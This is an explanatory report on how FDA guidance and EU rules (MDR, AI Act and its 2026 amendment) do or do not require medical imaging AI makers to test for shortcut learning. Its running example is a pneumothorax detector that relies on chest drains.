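Combining searches covers more kinds of cue only to the extent that the searches miss different kinds. ShortKit-ML and OSCAR both depend on recorded attributes, so neither is likely to find a cue related to something the hospital never recorded.

A developer can measure how well a search detects a kind of cue by planting examples in the training images, retraining the model, checking that it has learned them, and then running the search. If the search finds all 20 planted text markers, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its detection rate is 86%. That figure applies only to similar markers, at similar strength and in similar images, and not to other cues such as scanner noise. The developer can also only plant kinds of cue that somebody has already thought of.

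## What does the US Food and Drug Administration ask for?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns makers of imaging software about shortcuts, but in its draft guidance on testing AI devices it does not ask for results at several shortcut strengths or for a minimum number of conflicting cases. Even the final version of the guidance will contain recommendations rather than rules.

### Three routes to market

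According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The review a device needs before sale depends on its class and on whether a comparable device is already on the market:

| Route | Type of device | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Usually moderate risk, with a comparable device already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to that device in intended use, technology and performance |
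| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, and new in kind | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk | The same assurance, supported by clinical evidence |

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most of them went through 510(k) review. The Congressional Research Service notes that an exemption from this review had been under consideration for several types of AI radiology device. The maker of an exempt device would not have to show the FDA any test results before selling it.

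When the FDA authorises a new type of device through the De Novo route, it can impose special controls, which are binding requirements for that device and later ones of the same type. In principle, these controls could include testing for shortcuts on conflicting cases.

### How a weak test can pass from one device to the next

In a 510(k) submission, the older device used for comparison is called the predicate. Suppose the predicate is the drain-reader from the earlier example, which scored 95% on 1,000 X-rays with ρ = 0.95. A new product that also reads only the drain would get the same score on those X-rays, so comparing overall accuracy would give no reason to object to it. Once authorised, the new product could be the predicate for a third. A product that ignores drains and is right in 93% of cases of every kind would look two points worse than the predicate, although at ρ = 0.5 it would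 score 93% and the predicate would score 50%.

The FDA could break this chain, because it decides which tests a device needs according to its risk. A reviewer could ask for separate results for patients with and without drains. But showing equivalence to a predicate does not by itself require a better test than the predicate had.

The FDA recommends comparing a diagnostic device with another device, a clinician or the standard of care on the same patients. This prevents either side from getting easier cases, but both are still tested on cases with the same shortcut strength. A radiologist who is right in 94% of cases would also be right less often than the drain-reader on the 1,000 X-rays.

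Guidance on choosing a predicate might help. The FDA device centre's work plan, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, listed this guidance as "under construction", along with guidance on using clinical data in 510(k) submissions.

### The status of the January 2025 draft

The most relevant text is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers devices from design to monitoring after sale. Every page is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation". The FDA explains that "should" means recommended but not required, and that makers may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

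In its plan for fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, the FDA put the final version of its January 2025 draft guidance on its B-list, for documents it publishes if resources permit, but did not finish it that year. On 1 October 2026, the FDA made the document a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). At that point, the draft was still the latest version, and any changes the FDA intends to make were not yet public.

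### Confounders and representative data

Like researchers, the FDA warns that a model can learn features that are specific to a scanner, a clinical site or a group of patients and have little to do with the disease. Its examples include a dataset in which all the images of diseased patients came from a single instrument, and a ruler that appears in photographs of melanomas. It also recognises that testing can miss the problem if the test set has the same confounders as the development data.

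The FDA's main remedy is representative test data. It asks makers to describe the patients' demographics, the severity and subtypes of disease, the imaging equipment, and the conditions in which staff took the images, such as in an intensive care unit. It also asks them to show how the data are distributed across these characteristics.

Representative data help against cues introduced by the way data were collected. A ruler that appears only in one archive's melanoma photographs will lose its predictive value in a sample of ordinary patients. But a representative sample of hospital patients does not help against a cue such as a chest drain, because the sample preserves the association between drains and pneumothorax.

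Whether a test set counts as representative depends largely on the intended use that the maker declares. If the product is meant to find undiagnosed pneumothoraces, a test set full of patients already treated with drains is unrepresentative. The same test set could pass if the declared use is only to detect pneumothorax in adult chest X-rays.

### Separate test data and several sites

The FDA asks makers to keep the test data away from the developers and, in general, to collect them at sites that supplied no development data. It considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A maker that uses foreign data should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States. Makers should also finalize the analysis plan before the study and not change the model after seeing the results.

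These recommendations address leakage and repeated tuning on the test set. They are less reliable against shortcuts, because three new hospitals may all share the cue the model relies on. Pooling their data can even raise the score, as happened in the mammography study by Tsue and colleagues. Reporting results by site, as the FDA advises, would reveal this inflation.

The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor images before analysing them, because those images may be the difficult ones. Suppose the drain-reader's quality filter rejects 40 of the 1,000 X-rays, and 25 of these are conflicting cases, perhaps because many came from a portable machine. The model is right on 935 of the remaining 960, or 97.4%. The FDA suggests a worst-case calculation that counts every rejected image as an error, which gives 93.5%.

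### Subgroup results

The FDA recommends planning subgroup analyses in advance, generally by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and imaging equipment. It adds "other relevant confounding factors", which could include a chest drain or a text marker. The draft does not list these factors, so the maker has to identify them.

The FDA asks for enough patients to give a statistically reliable result in a subgroup only if the maker claims a specific level of performance for that subgroup. Otherwise, it asks for "reasonable numbers", which it does not define. For example, a maker could report on 20 untreated pneumothorax patients. Even if the model made no confident errors among them, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its rate of such errors would be 13.9%.

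The choice of measure matters as much as the number of patients. On the 1,000 X-rays, the drain-reader has the following results:

| Patients | Number | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| With a drain | 500 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Without a drain | 500 | 95% | 0% | 100% |

A maker that reported only accuracy for each subgroup could truthfully say that its product works equally well with and without drains. Sensitivity and specificity expose the shortcut because, within each subgroup, they separate the cases where the shortcut gives the right answer from those where it gives the wrong one. The FDA lists sensitivity and specificity among the possible measures for a yes-or-no diagnosis, but it does not tell makers to report them for every subgroup.

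### Robustness

The recommendation closest to a shortcut test is on robustness. The FDA's draft recommends that makers assess how the model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as far as the risk justifies it. A reviewer could reasonably count a different mix of drains and diagnoses as such a change, but the draft does not mention this example. Its appendix on performance validation instead lists changes such as rotation, light intensity and random noise, which test whether an output is stable but do not remove a particular cue.

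The FDA does not ask for accuracy at several values of ρ, or set a minimum number of conflicting cases, in the sections on data management and validation or in that appendix. A maker could still add both to the study plan that the FDA recommends, which includes a justified sample size and success criteria set in advance. The FDA also prefers a confidence limit to a bare percentage and recommends accounting for repeated images of the same patient. The limit on confident errors works the same way.

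The FDA's usual standard is a two-sided 95% interval, which is stricter than the one-sided limit used earlier. To show that the rate of confident errors is below 1%, a maker would therefore need 368 conflicting cases without such an error, instead of 299.

Edited images could also be part of the evidence. The FDA allows a submission to contain synthetic data if the maker explains how it generated them and why they suit the purpose. For an X-ray with the drain edited out, the explanation would have to cover sham edits and expert review. The FDA is more sceptical of visual explanations such as heat maps, which it warns could seriously mislead users unless the maker has validated them. A maker can discuss an unusual test with the agency before submitting the device.

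### When the test includes a doctor

For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which doctors read the same images with and without the software. This reflects the seventh of the FDA's guiding principles for good machine learning practice, which is that makers should focus on how the human and the AI perform together, rather than on the model alone.

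A reader study could show whether doctors notice the software's shortcut errors. But its overall result has the same weakness as any other score from a fixed test set. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 94% of the 1,000 cases, whether or not the drain matches the diagnosis. The software helps them with 20 more of the aligned cases but misleads them in ten of the conflicting ones:

| | Aligned cases correct | Conflicting cases correct | Overall |
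|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 893 of 950 | 47 of 50 | 94% |
| Doctors with software | 913 of 950 | 37 of 50 | 95% |

The study would count as a success, although the doctors' accuracy in conflicting cases had fallen from 94% to 74%.

### What is binding?

US law does impose some duties on makers, but they are general ones:

| Subject | What the FDA asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Identify and reduce them in the data | Recommended |
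| Test data | Independent, usually from different sites | Recommended |
| Subgroups | Results by patient group, site, equipment and confounder | Recommended |
| Robustness | Tests of foreseeable changes, depending on risk | Recommended |
| Quality system | Design validation and risk management | Binding |
| Harm after sale | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Binding |
| Monitoring plan | A plan to detect changes in performance | Recommended, but the FDA can make it binding for a device or type of device |
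| Varied shortcut strength, or a minimum of conflicting cases | Not mentioned in the draft's recommendations on validation | None |

A maker can legally choose a different test from the one the FDA recommends, but it still has to convince the FDA that its device meets the legal standard for its regulatory route. Reviewers can therefore make a recommendation hard to ignore in practice.

The binding duty to manage risk could also cover shortcuts, if the maker recognises one as a hazard. But the FDA generally does not check compliance with the quality system rules when it reviews a 510(k) submission. It could therefore miss an untested shortcut at the stage when it reviews most imaging software.

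### What the public can learn about the tests

The FDA publishes a summary for most of its authorisations. For AI devices, it recommends that the summary include the size and source of the development and test datasets, the patients' demographics, and how the maker kept the two datasets independent. It also suggests a model card, a short standard description of the device that can cover known biases, failure modes and groups with too little data. The model card is optional, and makers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

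The FDA acknowledges that the public has consistently asked for more information about how makers design and validate these devices. Even a summary that followed every recommendation might not help a hospital worried about chest drains. The hospital could learn that a test set had 1,000 X-rays from three sites and still not know how many showed an untreated pneumothorax. To calculate accuracy on aligned and conflicting cases, it needs results for all four combinations of drain and diagnosis. The FDA's list of recommended contents does not include a table of these results.

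### Monitoring and recalls

Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. They also have reporting duties for corrections and removals, the usual forms of a recall. These reports are unlikely to reveal a shortcut, because the software runs as designed and each missed pneumothorax looks like an ordinary diagnostic error. To trace the errors to a chest drain, someone would have to compare many patients and record which ones had a drain. A recall record that does not mention a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the product had none.

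Active monitoring is more likely to detect this kind of failure. The FDA suggests tracking changes in disease prevalence, patient demographics and input data, although it generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device. These measures alone can miss a change in how often a shortcut agrees with the diagnosis. Suppose that, after a change in referrals, half of a hospital's patients still have a drain and half still have a pneumothorax, but the agreement between drain and diagnosis falls from 95% to 50%. Software that diagnoses pneumothorax by the presence of a drain then falls from 95% to 50% accuracy, even though prevalence and the share of images with a drain are unchanged. To detect this, the hospital has to compare the software's output with confirmed diagnoses, at least for a sample of patients.

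The rules on monitoring may change. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has also told the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee these devices after sale.

### Retraining under a change control plan

A maker that changes a device after the FDA has authorised it generally has to file a further submission, such as a new 510(k). Since 2022, the law has allowed an exception, called a predetermined change control plan, for AI and other devices. The maker describes the planned changes, and how it will assess them, in its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without filing again.

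The FDA's current guidance for AI software is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August. RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA had issued an earlier final version in December 2024, with a new section on version control and maintaining a plan once the device is on the market. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August guidance covers all three routes to market and sets out when a change still needs a new submission.

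For a pneumothorax detector, a simple plan might work as follows:

1. The maker states that it will retrain the model once a year on X-rays from additional hospitals, without changing its design or intended use.
2. It sets aside 1,000 test X-rays and requires an accuracy of at least 94% on them.
3. After each retraining, it runs the new version on those X-rays.
4. If the version passes, the maker releases it and informs users as the plan requires.

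Suppose the original model uses only the lung and scores 95%. The new training data contain many treated patients, and the retrained model also learns to use the drain. If it behaves like the mixed model from the earlier example, it still scores 95% and passes the agreed test, even though it is now much less accurate on conflicting cases.

D'Amour and colleagues found that a different random seed can be enough to cause this, even without new training data. In this example, a performance requirement on the conflicting cases would catch the change, because the original model gets about 48 of the 50 right and the retrained one gets only about 28.

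The plan should also limit how often the maker may retrain and try again, because each attempt gives an unacceptable version another chance to pass.

A cue that is absent from the old test set is harder to catch. Suppose one of the additional hospitals stamps its X-rays and supplies mostly pneumothorax cases. The retrained model may learn to treat the stamp as a sign of pneumothorax, but none of the 1,000 agreed test images has a stamp. The model can still pass the test and then raise false alarms in healthy patients at the new hospital. Müller and Berens measured a similar effect with their retinal scans. The original test images lacked the planted filter, so testing on them did not reveal the shortcut.

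A plan can reduce this risk by adding test cases from each new hospital before its images enter the training set. Those cases have to include enough healthy patients, because those are the patients the stamp would cause the model to misclassify.

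## What do notified bodies in the European Union check?

Notified bodies mainly check how a manufacturer develops, tests and monitors its product, and they rely largely on the manufacturer's own test results. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess devices before they go on sale. Some of its questions could expose a shortcut, but neither EU law nor the notified bodies' own questionnaire defines a shortcut test or sets a pass mark for one.

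The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) of 2017 governs certification today. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties on data, bias and accuracy, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for these devices.

### From risk class to certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell a pneumothorax detector to European hospitals. Under the MDR, the process has six steps:

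1. The company determines the risk class. Software that informs a diagnosis is at least Class IIa, which is enough to require a notified body. It is Class IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in a patient's health, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
2. The company compiles a technical file, which describes the detector's intended use, design, risks and test results.
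3. It writes a clinical evaluation, which sets out the evidence that the detector is safe and works in patients.
4. The notified body audits the company's quality management system, including its procedures for developing software, handling data and managing risks.
5. The notified body reviews the technical documentation and, if satisfied, issues a certificate for up to five years. The company can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.
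6. After sale, the company monitors the product and reports serious incidents to the authorities. The notified body audits the company again at least once a year.

The clinical evaluation could reveal a drain shortcut if its data include enough untreated patients. MDCG 2025-6 (MDCG, 2025), joint guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board, states that clinical data must be representative of the intended use. For a detector meant to find undiagnosed pneumothoraces, this is a strong argument against a test set full of chest drains. As with the FDA's advice, the argument would be weaker if the manufacturer declared a broader use.

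Manufacturers of medical software also have to show that its output is associated with a real clinical condition. The model from the earlier examples that relies on chest drains meets this requirement easily, because its output, "pneumothorax", is a recognised condition whichever part of the image led to that answer.

### Which files the notified body reads

A notified body may issue a certificate after reading the files of only some of the products it covers. The MDR requires it to assess at least one representative product from each group of similar devices in Class IIb, and at least one from each category in Class IIa. It then samples further files while the certificate is valid. MDCG confirms that these sampling rules will still apply to AI devices under the AI Act.

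Suppose the company has six chest X-ray products in the same Class IIb group, and the notified body selects the fracture detector. The company could then start selling its pneumothorax detector before the notified body has read that product's test results. Until it does, a shortcut test among those results would be of little use as an outside check. Class III products do not raise this problem, because the notified body assesses each product's file.

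When it does review a file, the notified body can ask for more evidence or tests. BSI's *Shaping Trust in AI* (2023), a set of slides from one notified body, lists specialised AI staff and facilities for testing datasets and models as additional requirements under the AI Act. An assessor working under the MDR alone is therefore more likely to question the company's shortcut test than to run one.

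### Questions that bear on shortcuts

*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) is a questionnaire from Team-NB and IG-NB, the European and German associations of notified bodies. It covers the MDR and the corresponding law on laboratory tests, but leaves the specific requirements of the AI Act to a later revision. Its use is voluntary, and its requirements apply to the manufacturer's processes rather than to the product.

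Several of the questions could lead a manufacturer to discover a drain shortcut. The table below paraphrases them and gives examples of a strong and a weak answer for the pneumothorax detector. Notified bodies do not prescribe these answers.

| Question | An answer that could expose the shortcut | An answer that would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| To what extent do the results rest on causal relationships? | Scores before and after editing out the drain, with sham edits | Heat maps for a few correctly diagnosed patients |
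| Has the manufacturer ruled out label leakage? | A count of drains in patients with and without a pneumothorax | A check that file names do not contain the diagnosis |
| How do the type and place of data collection affect the data? | Disease rates and results for each hospital and scanner | A list of participating hospitals |
| How good are the results for different features, as well as overall? | Sensitivity and specificity with and without a drain | Accuracy by age and sex |
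| Which cases does the model predict best and worst? | A review that records whether each error involves a drain | A remark that some images were blurred |

Label leakage means that the input contains information about the answer that would not be available when the product is used as intended. A chest drain is an example if the detector is meant for undiagnosed patients, because doctors insert the drain after the diagnosis. Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the manufacturer has investigated leakage and ruled it out. This is a demanding standard, but a manufacturer that takes leakage to mean only a diagnosis written in the image file could truthfully answer yes without checking for drains.

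The question about causal relationships comes closest to the definition of a shortcut. It is followed by "explainable AI" in brackets, which could encourage manufacturers to answer with heat maps. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, such explanations could not reliably reveal a shortcut that the user did not already suspect.

Team-NB and IG-NB also describe something like a paired test. They ask whether the manufacturer has considered how far individual features would have to change to alter the model's prediction. Editing a drain out of an X-ray is an experiment of this kind. However, they ask this particularly about tabular data, such as blood results, so the maker of an imaging product may decide that the question doesn't apply.

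The questionnaire cites laws or technical standards for many of its questions. None of the 11 questions on evaluating the model cites the MDR, and six, including the one about changing features, cite nothing. An assessor can still ask them, but may find it harder to insist on a particular test if the manufacturer objects.

### What a review of the errors could find

The question about the best and worst predictions may be the most useful, because it can be answered without naming a cue in advance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the same approach to discover that their model did worse on images without drains.

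The three models from the earlier example, with 95% accuracy each on the 1,000 X-rays, all make 50 errors. The errors are very different:

| Model | Errors in 950 aligned cases | Errors in 50 conflicting cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the drain | 0 | 50 |
| Reads only the disease | about 48 | about 2 |
| Mixed | about 28 | about 22 |

Conflicting cases make up 5% of the test set but about 44% of the mixed model's errors. A radiologist who recorded whether each of 50 images showed a drain would probably notice this. The manufacturer could then label all 1,000 images and measure accuracy separately on aligned and conflicting cases.

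Such a review works less well for a cue that people can't see, such as scanner noise. The reviewer would need a record of which scanner took each image. Team-NB and IG-NB ask manufacturers to describe all data sources, including clinics and devices, so the information should often be available.

A manufacturer that finds a weakness may also be able to disclose it instead of removing it. In their questionnaire, Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the instructions for use list factors that can reduce the product's performance. For the mixed model, the instructions could warn that it is less reliable in patients without a drain. But a doctor looking for an undiagnosed pneumothorax has little use for a detector with that limitation. Team-NB and IG-NB also ask whether the manufacturer has tested for blind trust among users, which matters most when the software assigns high confidence to wrong results.

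### Data and bias under the AI Act

The AI Act classifies a medical AI system as high-risk if the device rules require a notified body to assess it, as they do for most AI devices. MDCG notes an exception for software that a hospital makes and uses only in-house under the conditions of the MDR. This software does not need a notified body, so it is not high-risk under the Act, although its shortcuts can be just as harmful.

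Article 10 of the Act requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". A representative dataset can still contain a strong association between chest drains and pneumothorax, a limitation that also applies to the FDA's recommendations.

Article 10 also requires manufacturers to examine their data for biases that are "likely to affect the health and safety of persons", and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. This wording is broad enough to include a cue that has nothing to do with age, sex or race. If a detector misses untreated patients because most of the pneumothorax cases in its training data had drains, those patients' health is at risk, so a notified body could reasonably ask the manufacturer to investigate whether the detector relies on drains. Unlike the FDA's draft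 recommendations, the Article 10 requirement will be a legal duty once it applies.

But the Act does not specify how to carry out the examination. A manufacturer might compare the numbers of men and women in its dataset, find no imbalance, and never examine the medical devices visible in the images. MDCG lists age, gender, sex, race, ethnicity, location and medical condition among the characteristics the data should represent, along with the conditions of use and the measurement inputs. It also says that good data help identify "circumstances and subgroups where the model may underperform". It does not mention drains, text markers or any other specific cue.

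Testing for a demographic shortcut may require sensitive information, such as a patient's ethnic origin. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added to the Act, allows manufacturers to process such data to detect and correct bias if they cannot do so effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. They have to protect the sensitive data and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

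Another condition prohibits other parties from accessing the sensitive data. Read literally, it could prevent a notified body from repeating the manufacturer's test on the same data. The notified body would then have to rely on the manufacturer's results or find other patients whose data it could lawfully use.

### Accuracy and the missing pass mark

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness but gives no figure. The manufacturer must state the product's accuracy, and the measures used to assess it, in the instructions for use. Reporting an overall accuracy of 95% would satisfy this requirement whether the model detects disease or drains. Robustness includes resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the software or its surroundings. A hospital with a different mixture of drains and diagnoses might count as a change in surroundings, but the Act does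 not describe a test for this.

Article 9, on risk management, comes closer to a statistical test. It requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. An upper limit on the rate of confident errors in conflicting cases would qualify if the manufacturer set it before seeing the results. The tolerated rate would then determine how many conflicting cases the manufacturer needed, as the calculations for confident errors showed. However, the Act leaves the choice of measure and the tolerated rate to the manufacturer, who could instead choose a threshold for overall accuracy.

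A more detailed requirement could come from technical standards. In 2025, MDCG reported that a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC was developing harmonised standards on data and bias. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but if manufacturers follow one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers. A standard that required separate results for aligned and conflicting cases would therefore have considerable influence. If it required separate results only for demographic groups, shortcuts might be easier to overlook, because manufacturers could comply without testing for drains or scanner noise.

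The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because these standards were delayed. The Commission also has to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how makers of products such as medical devices can comply without duplicating work. Until the Commission or the standards organisations specify more, each manufacturer has to propose its own test, and each notified body has to decide whether that test is enough.

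### Can the notified body run its own test?

The AI Act, as legislators adopted it in 2024, gave notified bodies stronger powers to investigate. Article 43(3) applied several paragraphs of the Act's Annex VII to the certification of medical devices. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises what they allow:

1. The notified body examines the technical documentation.
2. If necessary, it can get full access to the training, validation and test data.
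3. If the documentation does not clearly show compliance, it can carry out additional tests itself or commission them.

Under Annex VII, a notified body that is not satisfied with the manufacturer's tests "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate".

Even the second step would help greatly in finding shortcuts. With the 1,000 test X-rays and the model's answer for each, a radiologist working for the notified body could label the drains without running the software again. At half a minute per image, this would take a little over eight hours. The assessor could then calculate the accuracy for each of the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax, even if the manufacturer had reported only the overall accuracy.

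The third step would let the notified body test the software on patients the manufacturer had not chosen. Team-NB warns that such tests depend on high-quality, well-documented and independent datasets, and that getting access to enough of them is a critical challenge. For a drain test, the datasets must also contain enough conflicting cases. The planned European Health Data Space, which is meant to make health records available for such purposes, may eventually help, but Team-NB does not expect it to be fully in place in time. To access the manufacturer's own data, the notified body needs a secure transfer and an agreement that complies with EU privacy law.

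The MDR lets manufacturers choose among routes to certification, including one based mainly on their quality management system. In 2023, before the final version of the Act, BSI also asked how a notified body that wanted to test the model itself could do so within the route the manufacturer had chosen.

It is uncertain how much of the testing power remains. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment removed Article 43(3)'s references to the relevant paragraphs of Annex VII. In a position paper on the proposal, BSI (2026) argued that this would no longer allow notified bodies to review or test the datasets of medical AI products, so bias and gaps in the data could go undetected. BSI asked legislators to restore the references.

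In its explanation of the final amendment, the European Union calls the change to this part of Article 43(3) a "technical correction" and does not mention access to datasets. MDCG's 2025 guidance on the power describes the earlier text. Anyone planning a certification for 2028 should therefore go by the amended wording of Article 43(3), not MDCG's guidance or the Commission's proposal.

If a notified body no longer has this power, it can still ask the manufacturer for more evidence under the MDR, such as separate results for patients with and without drains. The manufacturer would then choose the images, label the drains and run the model, and the notified body would have to judge from the report whether the manufacturer had done this properly.

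### Surveillance after sale

The MDR requires manufacturers to plan how they will monitor a product on the market. Team-NB and IG-NB ask how the manufacturer will find out whether patients' data still resemble the training data, and at what level of performance it will take action. The manufacturer sets that level, as it does before sale.

Notified bodies also ask about two kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the images or patients, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the images and the diagnosis, such as the weaker link between drains and pneumothorax in the FDA monitoring example. Manufacturers need confirmed diagnoses from hospitals to detect concept drift.

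The product can change this relationship. Suppose the software detects pneumothoraces sooner, so doctors insert drains sooner. More of the hospital's later pneumothorax X-rays will then show a drain. If the manufacturer retrains the model on these images, the drain will be a better predictor than before, and the new version may rely on it more. The questionnaire calls predictions that affect their own outcomes "performative prediction". It advises manufacturers to look for such effects and, if necessary, observe a control group that the software has not influenced.

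Notified bodies generally do not certify a product that continues to learn in use unless the manufacturer ensures that it stays within the limits of the original validation. A manufacturer that retrains its model at intervals may need a new assessment if performance changes enough. The AI Act allows a notified body to assess planned changes in advance for products that continue to learn. As with the FDA's change control plans, advance assessment helps against new shortcuts only if the agreed tests include conflicting cases.

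The Act will also require high-risk products to log events automatically, and hospitals to monitor how the products operate. MDCG expects the logs to help trace problems caused by biased data. But such logs do not normally record which medical devices are visible in the image, so someone would still have to label the drains.

### When the new duties apply

The 2026 amendment leaves several important dates before the high-risk duties start:

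| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that may limit duties overlapping with the device rules |
| 27 January 2028 | End of the 18 months in which existing notified bodies can assess AI products under certain conditions without a new designation |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk duties apply to medical devices |

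The acts due in August 2027 could affect the duties most relevant to shortcuts. The Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15, which include the duties on data and accuracy, where product law offers at least equivalent protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. Equivalent protection against bias in training data would be hard to show from the current MDR. MDCG acknowledges that the MDR addresses the risks of medical software but does not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

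A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a product model before the high-risk rules apply can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A pneumothorax detector that relies on chest drains could therefore remain on sale after August 2028 without anyone examining its training data under Article 10. The MDR would still apply, including its duties to manage risks and monitor the product.

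There may also be too few notified bodies. The temporary arrangement for existing bodies ends about six months before the duties begin, so they will need a designation under the AI Act by then. In a statement on the political agreement behind the amendment, Team-NB warned that the designation procedure might not start until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and certify the products. BSI points out that authorities approved the existing bodies for their expertise in medical devices, without examining whether their staff could assess risks specific to AI. A hurried assessor without expertise in those risks is unlikely to ask for conflicting cases unprompted.

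### Should the device rules take precedence?

The amendment keeps medical devices in Section A of the Act's Annex I, so manufacturers must comply with the Act directly. In December 2025, the Commission had instead proposed making the device rules primary, as part of its plan to revise the MDR (COM(2025) 1023). MedTech Europe, the association of device manufacturers, supports that approach, while civil society groups and the TÜV association, which represents German testing organisations, oppose it.

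The main argument for the change is that applying two laws to the same product can duplicate paperwork, create conflicting interpretations and raise costs. The EU accepted similar reasoning for machinery, which the 2026 amendment moved to Section B, so machinery law will contain most of the AI requirements. The change might also ease the shortage of notified bodies. Team-NB warns that applying the Act directly may force bodies that already certify medical devices to go through an entirely new designation.

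BSI opposes moving product laws such as the MDR to Section B. It argues that this would weaken the role of harmonised standards and notified bodies, make AI requirements depend on later changes to each product law, and create differences between sectors. Manufacturers would also face uncertainty while the Commission prepared those changes.

Team-NB and BSI seem to disagree about how much the decision to keep devices in Section A matters. According to Team-NB, it does not affect what developers have to do, because the same requirements would otherwise have become part of the MDR. Whether that is true for shortcuts depends on which requirements legislators would have transferred. For machinery, the European Union has told the Commission to carry over the AI Act's requirements on data, accuracy, risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale. That list leaves out Article 43, which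 gives notified bodies the power to see datasets and run their own tests. If legislators used the same list for medical devices, manufacturers would still have to look for bias, but notified bodies would have no power under the Act to check the data themselves.
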